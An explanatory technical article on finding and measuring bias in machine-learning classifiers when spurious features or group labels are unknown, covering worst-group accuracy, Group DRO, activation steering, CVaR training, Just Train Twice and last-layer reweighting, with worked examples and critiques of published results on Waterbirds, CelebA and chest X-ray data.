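# Finding and measuring bias in AI models when the spurious features or group labels are unknown

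## Spurious features, group labels and the steps that need them

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes. It is given thousands of examples, such as photographs, X-rays or loan applications, together with the right answers, and training adjusts it until its predictions match. The classifier can use anything in the input that correlates with the answer, even if it has nothing to do with the task. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives a well-known example. Cows mostly appear in photographs of pastures and camels in photographs of deserts, so a classifier may rely on the colour of the ground and mistake a cow on sand for a camel. People use "bias" in an AI model to mean either this kind of error or unequal treatment of people, as when a model misses a disease more often in women than in men.

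Engineers have many methods for measuring and reducing both kinds. Most of these methods require someone to know which irrelevant feature the model relies on, or which group each person belongs to, and often nobody does.

### The basic terms

A spurious feature is a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task, such as the pasture in a photo of a cow. A core feature is relevant to the task and keeps predicting the label when circumstances change, such as the cow's shape.

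Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it is not causal, but only 12 of the 287 machine-learning papers that Bell and Wang analysed used a causal definition. More often, papers called a correlation spurious because it fails on new data (126 papers), has no bearing on the task (104), does harm (80) or is not one a person would use (53). A paper could give several of these reasons. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness mostly reflects what the developer wants from the model. That seems right for the pasture, since the grass would be a core feature if the task were to guess where a photograph was taken.

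A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law restricts unequal treatment. Whether an attribute is spurious depends instead on the task and the data, so an attribute can be protected, spurious or both. Sex is both in a hair-colour classifier. CelebA, a widely used collection of celebrity photographs, contains few blond men, and *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) explains that this scarcity makes sex a spurious feature for a model that should look at hair. A patient's age is a protected attribute in many settings but is still a legitimate clue to osteoporosis.

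A hospital's mark on an X-ray is a spurious feature but not a protected attribute. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% of the images showed pneumonia, and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% did. Because these rates differ so much, ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. (AUC is the chance that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5.) A separate network, trained to identify the hospital, was right on more than 99.9% of the images from these two sources. Heat maps showed that it responded to a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right.

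The heat maps come from the network trained to identify the hospital, although later accounts often say that the pneumonia model relied on that token. The hospital-identifying network did not need the token, since on average about 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image each identified the hospital with at least 95% certainty. To test the pneumonia models, Zech and colleagues built a training set in which 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia. The resulting model reached an AUC of 0.899 on new images from the same two sources and 0.641 on images from Indiana. A model trained with equal pneumonia rates at both sources reached 0.739 and 0.732. The models were evidently using the hospital to predict pneumonia, through whatever traces it left in the image.

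A group label is an annotation that gives an example's value for a spurious feature or protected attribute. Examples that share a class label *y* and an attribute value *a* form a group, g = (y, a), so hair colour and sex, with two values each, give four groups. In audits of people, "group" usually means everyone with the same value of a protected attribute, regardless of class label.

### Three measures and a worked example

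Write ŷ for the model's prediction. The usual measure of damage from a spurious feature is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the model serves worst:

$$\min_{g}\ \Pr(\hat y = y \mid g)$$

Audits of people more often compare rates of decisions. The demographic parity gap is the largest difference between groups in the rate of positive decisions:

$$\max_{a,a'}\ \bigl|\Pr(\hat y = 1 \mid a) - \Pr(\hat y = 1 \mid a')\bigr|$$

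The equalized odds gap makes the comparison separately among people whose true label is positive (true-positive rates) and among those whose true label is negative (false-positive rates). Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2023), in *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors*, keep the two differences apart; taking the larger gives a single number:

$$\max_{a,a'}\ \max_{j\in\{0,1\}}\ \bigl|\Pr(\hat y = 1 \mid a, y=j) - \Pr(\hat y = 1 \mid a', y=j)\bigr|$$

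Suppose a hair-colour classifier gives these results on 1,000 test photographs (the counts are invented):

| Group | Photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark-haired men | 400 | 396 | 99% |
| Dark-haired women | 400 | 380 | 95% |
| Blond women | 160 | 154 | 96% |
| Blond men | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

Average accuracy is 95% and worst-group accuracy is 50%. Blond men are 4% of the photographs, so even if the classifier got all of them wrong, average accuracy would fall only to 93%.

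If "blond" is the positive decision, the true-positive rate is 50% for men and 96% for women, and the false-positive rates are 1% and 5%, so the equalized odds gap is 46 percentage points. The classifier calls 24 of the 440 men and 174 of the 560 women blond, a demographic parity gap of about 26 points. A classifier that made no errors would have an equalized odds gap of zero but a demographic parity gap of more than 19 points, because a larger share of the women in this sample are blond. Whether that remaining gap is a fault depends on what the decision is for, and for hair colour it isn't.

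### Ordinary training and Group DRO

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the model parameters θ that make the average loss over all n training examples as small as possible, where the loss ℓ is a number for how wrong a prediction is:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

A rare group hardly counts in that average. Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the average loss of the worst group instead, with $n_g$ the number of training examples in group g:

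$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, compared average and worst-group accuracy on CelebA, with hair colour as the label and sex as the spurious feature. Blond men make up 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs, less than 1%. Ordinary training reached 94.8% on average and 41.1% on the worst group.

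Group DRO with the usual settings also got 41.1% on the worst group. A large network can fit every training photograph, including those of blond men. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so minimizing the largest group loss has almost no effect, and the failure appears only on new photographs. Sagawa and colleagues used a strong penalty on large weights to keep the network from fitting the training data perfectly. Group DRO then reached 86.7% on the worst group, against 37.8% for ordinary training with the same penalty. Its average accuracy was slightly lower, at 93.5% against 95.8%.

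### Where prior knowledge comes in

Training and checking a model in this way takes prior knowledge at four points:

1. naming the feature, that is, deciding which attribute to worry about;
2. labelling the training examples with its value;
3. choosing settings, such as the strength of the penalty, and picking among trained models on a validation set (data held out for the purpose);
4. testing the finished model group by group.

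A method may not need one of these but still need the others. Claims that a method "needs no group labels" often apply only to the training examples.

Spurious features have to be named first because they are used to define the groups. Sagawa and colleagues defined their groups using spurious correlations they already knew about, including one they had created themselves by combining photographs of birds with land or water backgrounds. This protects only against the listed features, and Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) warn in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that a model may come to rely on other spurious features while training suppresses the listed one.

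Group DRO needs a group label on every training example. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tried to get these labels automatically with spectral relevance analysis, which makes a heat map for each image of the regions that influenced the prediction and then clusters similar heat maps. The method worked well when the spurious feature was the brightness of a plain background. In a task about smiling, where the feature was the opacity of a watermark, it assigned 30 images to one rare group, and only 6 of them had the right label. In the hair-colour task, where the feature was sex, it produced no usable labels, and the images often clustered by background colour instead. Delzer and Bender knew which feature they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who did not could have reproduced even their acceptable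 clusters.

Ye and colleagues note that methods that train without group labels generally still need some labelled held-out data, to choose a model or to train an estimator of the groups. Delzer and Bender show that model selection can fail badly when there is too little of this data. They kept validation sets as skewed as the training data, with two examples in each rare group. On tissue slides from two hospitals, the model with the best validation accuracy scored 99% on the validation set but 0% on its worst group, and 55% on a balanced test set. Adding group labels does not help much at that size, since accuracy on two images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

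Testing a model on data from another source can partly substitute for knowing the spurious feature or having group labels. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, models that did well on new images from their own sources lost half their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. Such a drop shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the feature. A model can also rely on a spurious feature without its performance dropping. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) with a chest drain, a tube visible on X-rays. Zech and colleagues point out that a model that detects drains could do well at every hospital and still miss patients who haven't been treated yet. A tester needs to know which images contain a drain to detect this failure.

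### Why the knowledge is missing

Sometimes nobody suspects the spurious feature. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department with 100% accuracy. The wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours and distinctive text. The researchers noticed this only when they went through the images by hand. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could have used these differences to help predict it. Ye and colleagues add that some spurious features may be low-level patterns that people cannot perceive, however closely they look.

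Annotation also takes a lot of work, and Ye and colleagues stress that it often requires experts. For *PCXR-Copilot* (2026), six trained annotators outlined the tubes and other devices on children's chest X-rays, and the work took ten months, including checks by senior staff. Labelling an image only as "drain" or "no drain" is faster, but the large public X-ray collections mostly lack even these labels. The hand-made drain labels for the NIH collection cover 3,709 images, all of them with pneumothorax. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) therefore used a trained network to label the images without pneumothorax. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) also used a drain detector for CheXpert, another large collection, and discarded every image on which the detector was unsure.

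It is doubtful how far conclusions can rely on such labels. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier model that detected pneumothorax with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. With MedCLIP, a model pretrained on medical images and reports, they found a much smaller difference, 0.840 against 0.812. But the drain labels on their negative cases came from a network, and of five images they inspected by eye, three were labelled "no drain" although a drain was visible. The gap may really be smaller, or wrong labels may have hidden part of it.

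When the data describe people, group labels may never have been recorded. Bharti and colleagues mention a public pneumonia dataset that dozens of radiologists annotated but that didn't include age, sex or race, so nobody could check the models built on it for fairness. They write that such data go missing because of privacy or because someone thought them unnecessary. When a form does ask, people may decline to answer. *A Survey on Fairness Without Demographics* (Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji, 2024) gives the example of credit card applications on which the demographic questions are optional. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) adds job applicants who withhold their sex in fields dominated by the opposite sex because they fear discrimination. People who answer may differ from those who don't, so a partial set of labels can be misleading as well as incomplete.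 Both surveys also point to laws in Europe and in American lending that restrict the collection or use of the attributes needed to test for discrimination.

Finally, the categories may not suit the task or the data. Wang and colleagues cite a study of face-analysis software that recorded skin type instead of race, because racial categories vary across time and place and people within one category can look very different. They suggest that dialect may matter more than race or skin type for a filter that flags toxic comments. Image features can also be hard to categorize. Delzer and Bender had to divide watermark opacity and ovarian follicle size into two values each, and many follicles were close to the cutoff. A category can also be too small to use. PadChest, a Spanish X-ray collection, lists the sex of 14 patients as "other", and Pedersen and colleagues kept these patients in the data but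 left them out of the comparison by sex.

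## Steering classifiers with a direction computed from labelled groups

Group DRO changes how engineers train a model. Another approach is to leave the trained model's weights alone and edit its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, each time it runs. Researchers first did this with language models, using steering vectors. A steering vector is a direction in activation space that corresponds to a behaviour or concept, and adding or removing it changes the model's output. In *No Training Wheels*, Gupta, Sethi and Sethi (2025) applied the idea to classifiers that rely on a spurious feature. They call their method training-free because it doesn't change the model's weights, but it needs group labels at several steps.

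### Computing and removing the direction

The classifiers are transformers. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. It also includes one extra vector, the class token, which gathers information from the whole image. Each layer computes an update for each vector and adds it to that vector. Researchers call these running totals the residual stream. After the last layer, a linear classifier reads the class token and outputs the label. BERT, a text model that Gupta and colleagues also tested, works the same way but uses pieces of words instead of patches.

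To find the direction, Gupta and colleagues take one class and split its training examples by the spurious feature. For blond hair in CelebA, blond women are the over-represented group and blond men the under-represented one. They run the model on both groups, average the activations at each layer *l*, and subtract:

$$r^{(l)} = \mu^{(l)}_{\text{over}} - \mu^{(l)}_{\text{under}}$$

This is the difference of means. Since everyone in both groups is blond, hair colour should cancel out and sex should remain. Dividing r by its length gives a vector r̂ of length 1, and the removal step is

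$$x' = x - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top} x$$

Here r̂ᵀx is a number that measures the component of the activation x along r̂. The formula subtracts that component, so x′ has none left in that direction. Gupta and colleagues took this operation, called directional ablation, from work by Arditi and colleagues on why language models refuse requests. It is the same for every input, so applying it to a new photograph doesn't require knowing the person's sex.

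Gupta and colleagues tried two versions. In the "single layer" version, they take one candidate vector per layer from the class token and keep the one that performs best on a validation set. This vector comes from a single layer, but they remove it at all layers and positions. Removing it in only one place would let later layers add the component back, as *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) explains for language models. In the "full" version, each layer and position has its own vector, which they remove only there.

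### An example in two dimensions

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, (h, s). The blonder the hair, the higher h, while s is positive for women and negative for men. The classifier outputs "blond" when h + s is above zero, so it relies on sex as much as on hair. Blond women average (2, 3) and blond men (2, −3). The difference is (0, 6), and r̂ is (0, 1). For a blond man at (2, −3), r̂ᵀx is −3, and

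$$x' = (2, -3) - (-3)\,(0, 1) = (2, 0)$$

| Person | Before | h + s | After | h + s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond woman | (2, 3) | 5 | (2, 0) | 2 |
| Blond man | (2, −3) | −1 (wrong) | (2, 0) | 2 |
| Dark-haired woman | (−2, 3) | 1 (wrong) | (−2, 0) | −2 |
| Dark-haired man | (−2, −3) | −5 | (−2, 0) | −2 |

The removal corrects both errors. The abstract of *No Training Wheels* describes the method as subtracting the vector, but subtracting (0, 6) would move the blond man to (2, −9) and make his error worse.

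The example works partly because the two averages lie on opposite sides of zero. If s averaged 8 for women and 2 for men, and the classifier's threshold were 5 instead of 0, the removal would still set s to 0, and the classifier would classify all four people as dark-haired.

### Results on birds and faces

Gupta and colleagues tested the method on three image collections. Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the CelebA task is again to classify hair colour. UTKFace contains about 20,000 faces. Its label is sex and its spurious feature is age, because most males in the training data are children and most females are adults. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

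| Dataset and class behind the vector | Ordinary training | Single-layer vector | Full removal | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, waterbirds | 62.5 | 75.9 | 78.2 | 91.4 |
| Waterbirds, landbirds | 62.5 | 76.5 | 84.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA, blond | 47.8 | 64.8 | 62.2 | 88.9 |
| UTKFace, male | 74.3 | 79.7 | 51.0 | 81.6 |
| UTKFace, female | 74.3 | 76.5 | 47.1 | 81.6 |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, every variant improves on ordinary training but falls short of Group DRO. The best variant on each dataset trails it by 7 points on Waterbirds and 24 on CelebA. On UTKFace, the single-layer vector helps a little, while full removal lowers performance by more than 20 points. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the single-layer vector gives the largest improvement, which is true on CelebA and UTKFace but not on Waterbirds, where full removal did better.

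They also report results for MultiNLI, where a model has to decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious feature is a negation word such as "never", which often appears in contradictions. The MultiNLI rows contain errors. The figures for ordinary training, 47.8% on the worst group and 94.9% on average, repeat the CelebA figures. Full removal is reported to reach 77.67% on the worst group and 72.99% on average, which is impossible because an average over groups can't be lower than the lowest group. Sagawa and colleagues got 66.4% on the worst group and 82.8% on average with ordinary training of BERT on this task. The single-layer result of 69.9% would be a small gain over their 66.4%, but without the right baseline it is better to leave MultiNLI out.

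### Which network produced which number

The image comparisons have a problem too, because the last column of the table differs from the steering columns in the network as well as the method. Gupta and colleagues steered vision transformers, but the Group DRO figures for Waterbirds and CelebA come from Sagawa and colleagues, who trained a ResNet-50, an older, convolutional network. The Group DRO figure for UTKFace also appears in *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (Basu, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), which shares an author, Aviral Gupta, with the steering paper and used a ResNet-50 as well.

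The "before" figures for CelebA and UTKFace probably don't come from the steered models either. The CelebA pair, 47.8% and 94.9%, exactly matches what Sagawa and colleagues reported for a ResNet-50, and the UTKFace pair, 74.3% and 84.5%, exactly matches what Basu and colleagues reported for theirs. A different network would be very unlikely to match all four numbers to the decimal. If the baselines were copied, part of the apparent gain on these datasets may come from switching to a transformer, and the true effect of steering is unknown. The Waterbirds baseline, 62.5% on the worst group and 89.4% on average, matches neither paper, so that comparison looks sound.

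The same doubt applies to the comparison with a method that pretrains a network on balanced synthetic images before training it on real ones. *From Fake to Real* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2023) introduced this method, but the figures used in the comparison match the ResNet-50 runs by Basu and colleagues. Steering beats those figures on Waterbirds and, in the single-layer version, on UTKFace, but not on CelebA.

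The choice of pretrained network can matter more than steering. Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, fine-tuned vision transformers on Waterbirds with ordinary training. One pretrained on the 12.8 million images of ImageNet-21k reached 89.3% accuracy on the worst group, higher than any steered model in the table. A transformer of the same size pretrained on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet-1k reached 44.6%. Gupta and colleagues say only that their models were pretrained "e.g., on ImageNet", so it isn't clear whether steering would improve a stronger starting model.

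### Where the method needs prior knowledge

Someone has to choose the attribute first. This was easy for Gupta and colleagues because researchers use these datasets for their known spurious features. The method does not help find the spurious feature in a new dataset.

The next step is to split the training examples of one class by that attribute. This takes less labelling than Group DRO because a sample of that class is enough to estimate an average. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports that blond people appear in only 15% of CelebA's training photographs, and only a sample of those would need labels. But the sample has to include the rare group, which can be very small. Waterbirds has 56 waterbirds on land, and the UTKFace split that Basu and colleagues describe has 103 men and 934 boys.

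An average over so few images may be unstable. *From Behavior to Mechanism* tests for this by fitting the direction separately on two halves of its data. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Gupta and colleagues report no such test.

Choosing the layer requires a validation set. Gupta and colleagues keep the "most effective" vector without saying how they measure effectiveness. If they use worst-group accuracy, the validation set needs group labels too. The method also requires choosing between the two versions and, where both classes are skewed, between two vectors. On UTKFace, full removal scores nearly 30 points lower than the single-layer vector.

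Finally, checking whether steering worked requires group labels. On CelebA, average accuracy falls from 94.9% to 94.2% with the single-layer vector and to 93.5% with full removal. An engineer without group labels would see only this small loss and might well discard the method.

"Training-free" thus means that the method does not retrain the model. The method still requires group labels, although Gupta and colleagues criticise earlier methods for often requiring "access to sensitive group labels". They leave settings where labels are scarce to future work. Someone who has the labels may be able to make better use of them by retraining only the model's final linear layer. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) describes earlier work in which doing this on a held-out set with equal numbers from each group gave results similar to Group DRO.

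### What the vector captures when the split is wrong

The difference of means contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of examples, whatever the person who made the split had in mind. Suppose attribute *a* shifts the activations by a vector v_a, another attribute *b* shifts them by v_b, and the effects simply add up. If a share p₁ of the over-represented group and a share p₀ of the under-represented group have *b*, then splitting by *a* gives approximately

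$$r \approx v_a + (p_1 - p_0)\,v_b$$

If *b* is equally common in both groups, it cancels out. Otherwise part of it ends up in the vector.

The same formula, with *a* and *b* exchanged, covers a split by the wrong attribute. Suppose someone splits blond people by whether they wear glasses, and the share of women is about the same in both groups. The vector r then captures glasses, and removing it leaves the model's reliance on sex unchanged. If glasses don't affect the activations either, r is close to zero and is mostly chance variation. Scaling r to length 1 hides how small it was, and steering then removes an arbitrary direction from the activations. Removing a random direction for comparison would help reveal this. *From Behavior to Mechanism* includes this control, but Gupta and colleagues don't report one.

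Splitting by lipstick would do much better, because lipstick is closely correlated with sex in these photographs. Sagawa and colleagues tried something similar with Group DRO, replacing sex with lipstick and adding four unrelated attributes, such as glasses and smiling. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, about 8 points lower than with the correct attribute but still far higher than with ordinary training. A substitute attribute may therefore be good enough, but measuring how good requires some labels for the real attribute.

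Overlap harms the classifier more when the second attribute is a core feature. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the blond women in the training data also have paler hair than the blond men, so that they average (6.5, 3) instead of (2, 3). The difference is now (4.5, 6), and r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). Removing this direction changes the classifier's score from h + s to 0.16h − 0.12s. This removes most of the information about hair, and being male now counts as evidence of being blond. The classifier now gets the blond man and the dark-haired woman right and the other two people in the example wrong, the reverse of its original result.

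Something like this may explain the failure on UTKFace, which Gupta and colleagues don't explain. Men have beards and heavier jaws and boys don't, so the difference between boys and men includes much of what distinguishes men from women. Removing that difference at every layer could remove the core features along with age. Waterbirds is an easier case because its backgrounds were added artificially, so waterbirds on land should look much like waterbirds on water. In natural photographs, the species might also differ between land and water, and the vector would then include some of the bird's own features.

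### Steering against bias in language models

Steering vectors for bias in language models need similar knowledge. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues computed eight vectors from part of BBQ, a set of questions that test for stereotypes. Each vector was for one kind of social bias they had listed, such as age, gender or race. Results improved by an average of 12.8% on BBQ, but by 8.3% and 1% on two other tests, so a vector fitted to one test may do little on another. *BiasGym* (2025) uses pairs of stereotyped and unbiased paragraphs, with a language model writing the unbiased ones. This saves human annotation, but someone still has to specify the stereotype. It uses the layer where a simple classifier best separates the two kinds of text on held-out pairs.

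Two methods reduce the labelling further. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) weights each input by how much more probability the model gives to one concept than to its opposite, such as femaleness over maleness. The model's own outputs replace the labels, but a person still has to name the two concepts. *Discovering Bias in Latent Space* addresses models whose answers depend on the order of the options in a question. Its method finds the direction from a small number of unlabelled examples and matches a supervised method that uses 500 labels. This bias is unusually easy to study because anyone can reorder the options without annotating anything, but the researchers still had to choose option order as the bias to remove.

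## Bird and face classifiers trained without group labels

Steering needs group labels to compute its direction, but other methods retrain the classifier without group labels on any training examples. Researchers mostly test these methods on Waterbirds and CelebA, and some of the results depend on how the two datasets differ.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset that places birds from one collection of photographs (CUB) on land and water backgrounds from another (Places). In its training set, 95% of the birds in each class, waterbirds and landbirds, have the matching background. CelebA consists of real photographs with an unplanned correlation between hair colour and sex. In its training set, 94% of the blond people are women.

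Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, list the group sizes:

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,225 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 466 | 2,225 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Women, not blond | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| Men, not blond | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
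| Blond men | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |

CelebA's validation and test sets have about the same mix of groups as its training set, but in the Waterbirds validation and test sets, half the birds of each class have the "wrong" background. Anyone who uses the Waterbirds validation set therefore benefits from its creators' knowledge of the spurious feature, even after deleting the group labels. A new dataset would not come with a validation set balanced in this way, so CelebA is the more realistic test.

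The balanced test set also affects the published averages. Liu and colleagues report an average accuracy of 97.3% for ordinary training on Waterbirds, but they weight the four group accuracies by the groups' shares of the training set. A plain average over the test images would be about 86%. In CelebA, the rarest group in the test set is blond men, with only 180 images. If a model's true accuracy on that group is 85%, the standard error is 2.7 percentage points, so a lead of a point or two over another method is weak evidence that the method is better.

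### Protecting every subset above a chosen size

Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group, so it has to know the groups. One alternative is to minimise the loss of the worst subset of training examples, whatever they have in common, as long as the subset makes up at least a share α of the data:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\,\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)\quad\text{with}\quad \sum_i q_i = 1,\quad 0 \le q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}$$

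Here q_i is the weight on example i, and the cap on q_i keeps all the weight from going to a single example. The weighted loss is largest when the examples with the highest losses get the full permitted weight, so the objective is the average loss over the worst αn examples, which statisticians call the conditional value at risk (CVaR). For any group with at least αn members, spreading the weight evenly over the members respects the cap, so the group's average loss cannot exceed the maximum. Lowering the maximum therefore lowers an upper bound on the average loss of every such group, even if the groups are unlabeled.

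Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to fairness in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. They were concerned with services such as speech recognition, where users who get poor results may leave, so the next model has even less data about people like them. Their objective limits the weights differently, using the chi-squared divergence to measure distance from the training distribution, but it also requires only the size of the smallest group to protect.

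However, the worst αn examples may have little to do with the group that matters. Liu and colleagues found that only about 13% of blond men in CelebA were among the highest-loss examples. On Waterbirds, the share of waterbirds on land in the high-loss set varied between 1% and 10% during training. Compared with ordinary training, CVaR training raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 75.9% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 64.4% on CelebA, but average accuracy on CelebA fell from 95.6% to 82.5%. The choice of α also depended on group labels, because Liu and colleagues chose it by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Their value for CelebA, 0.00852, is exactly the share of blond men in the training data.

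Mislabelled examples make the problem worse. The usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. Suppose 50 of 1,000 training photographs have the wrong hair colour on record, and the model gives each wrong colour a probability of 0.05. Its loss on each of them is −ln 0.05, about 3.0. If the model gives a blond man a probability of 0.2 of being blond, its loss on him is only about 1.6. With α at 5%, the 50 mislabelled photographs get all the weight and the blond men get none. Better training doesn't solve this, because as the model learns to recognise blond hair, its loss on blond men falls while its loss on the mislabelled photographs rises, reaching 4.6 when it gives the wrong colour a probability of 0.01.

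Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020) tried to limit this effect in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*. They train a second model, the adversary, to set weights that raise the weighted loss, while the classifier is trained to lower it. The adversary computes each weight from the example's features and label, so it can raise the weight of a region of the data but cannot easily single out scattered examples. Random labelling errors therefore give it no pattern to find, but it can find errors concentrated in one kind of photograph as easily as it finds a neglected group.

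### Just Train Twice

A second family of methods uses the mistakes of a first model as a stand-in for the minority group. A model that relies on the background will misclassify waterbirds on land, so its errors should contain many of them. Just Train Twice (JTT), the method of Liu and colleagues, works as follows:

1. Train a first model in the ordinary way, but stop after T epochs (passes through the training data).
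2. Collect every training example that this model misclassifies. This is the error set.
3. Build a new training set that contains each example in the error set λ times and every other example once.
4. Train a second model on it in the ordinary way.

The early stop matters because a large network eventually fits every training example, which would leave the error set empty.

Liu and colleagues report how often each Waterbirds group appears in the error set, and one can estimate counts from these rates. The last two columns use λ = 50 as an illustration.

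| Group | Training images | In the error set | Count after step 3 | Share before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 | 3,694 | 73% → 21% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 69 | 3,565 | 4% → 20% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 | 7,721 | 22% → 44% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 2,457 | 1% → 14% |

A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of the original training set but only 65% of the new one. The second model can therefore gain much more training accuracy by learning about birds.

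More than half of the error set consists of waterbirds on water, for which the background is a correct clue. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because waterbirds are the rarer class. Removing these images lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. On CelebA, the reported rates imply an error set of about 14,000 photographs, of which three quarters show blond women and fewer than a tenth show blond men. Much of what JTT does, then, is rebalance the classes. Which images are chosen from each group seems to matter little. When Liu and colleagues replaced every Waterbirds image in the error set with a random one from the same group, accuracy fell by only 0.7 points.

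JTT reached 86.7% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds and 81.1% on the worst group of CelebA. Across these and the two text datasets that Liu and colleagues also used, it closed an average of 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and Group DRO. But average accuracy on CelebA fell from 95.6% to 88.0%.

JTT and CVaR training both give more weight to examples with high losses, but JTT selects these examples once and keeps the set fixed. To test whether this explains why JTT performs better, Liu and colleagues recomputed the set during the second round of training on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 77.1% when they updated the set every 10 epochs and 88.6% when they updated it every 50. They had no theory of why a fixed set works better.

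JTT still cannot distinguish rare examples from mislabelled ones. If a model hasn't memorised its training data, its predictions will disagree with most of the wrong labels, and step 3 then repeats those mislabelled examples λ times. A later method, BAM, shows how similar the two kinds of example look to a model. *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance* (Li, Liu and Hu, 2023) introduced BAM, which gives each training example its own adjustable numbers. These can absorb the example's loss, which puts less pressure on the network to fit hard examples. The examples the network gets wrong then become the error set. Hu and other colleagues had introduced these adjustable numbers in 2020 to keep a network from learning wrong labels.

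### Reweighting the last layer

Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) avoids the second full round of training. The method comes from *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, and it starts by training a model on 80% of the training data, with no early stop. The model may fit this data perfectly, but it will still make mistakes on the other 20%, mostly on the minority groups. AFR then freezes the network and retrains only its last layer on that 20%, with the weights

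$$\mu_i \propto \beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}$$

where p̂_i is the probability that the first model gave to the correct class, β makes up for unequal class sizes, and γ sets how strongly the weights favour badly predicted examples. A penalty keeps the new layer close to the old one. With γ = 4.4, an image to which the first model gave a 10% chance of the correct class counts 50 times as much as an image of the same class to which it gave 99%. On Waterbirds this value of γ brought the four groups' shares of the total weight to 23%, 15%, 31% and 31%, close to an even split.

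The retraining often takes less than a minute, and AFR's published worst-group scores are 90.4% on Waterbirds and 82.0% on CelebA. Wrong labels are still a problem with the gradual weights, because a mislabelled image has a low p̂ and so receives nearly the maximum weight.

### How the settings depend on group labels

JTT and AFR use no group labels in training, but both need them to choose settings. For JTT these include T, λ, the learning rate and the penalty on large weights. On Waterbirds, T worked well between 40 and 60 epochs and badly outside that range. Liu and colleagues chose all of these settings by worst-group accuracy on a labelled validation set. When they chose by average accuracy instead, the advantage over ordinary training disappeared:

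| Method | Waterbirds, chosen by worst group | Waterbirds, chosen by average | CelebA, chosen by worst group | CelebA, chosen by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR training | 75.9 | 62.0 | 64.4 | 36.1 |
| JTT | 86.7 | 62.5 | 81.1 | 40.6 |

These figures are worst-group accuracies in per cent. Both methods score below ordinary training's 72.6% and 47.2%, although its settings also came from the labelled validation set. Choosing settings by average accuracy tended to favour longer training and weaker penalties, which let the network fit the majority groups more closely.

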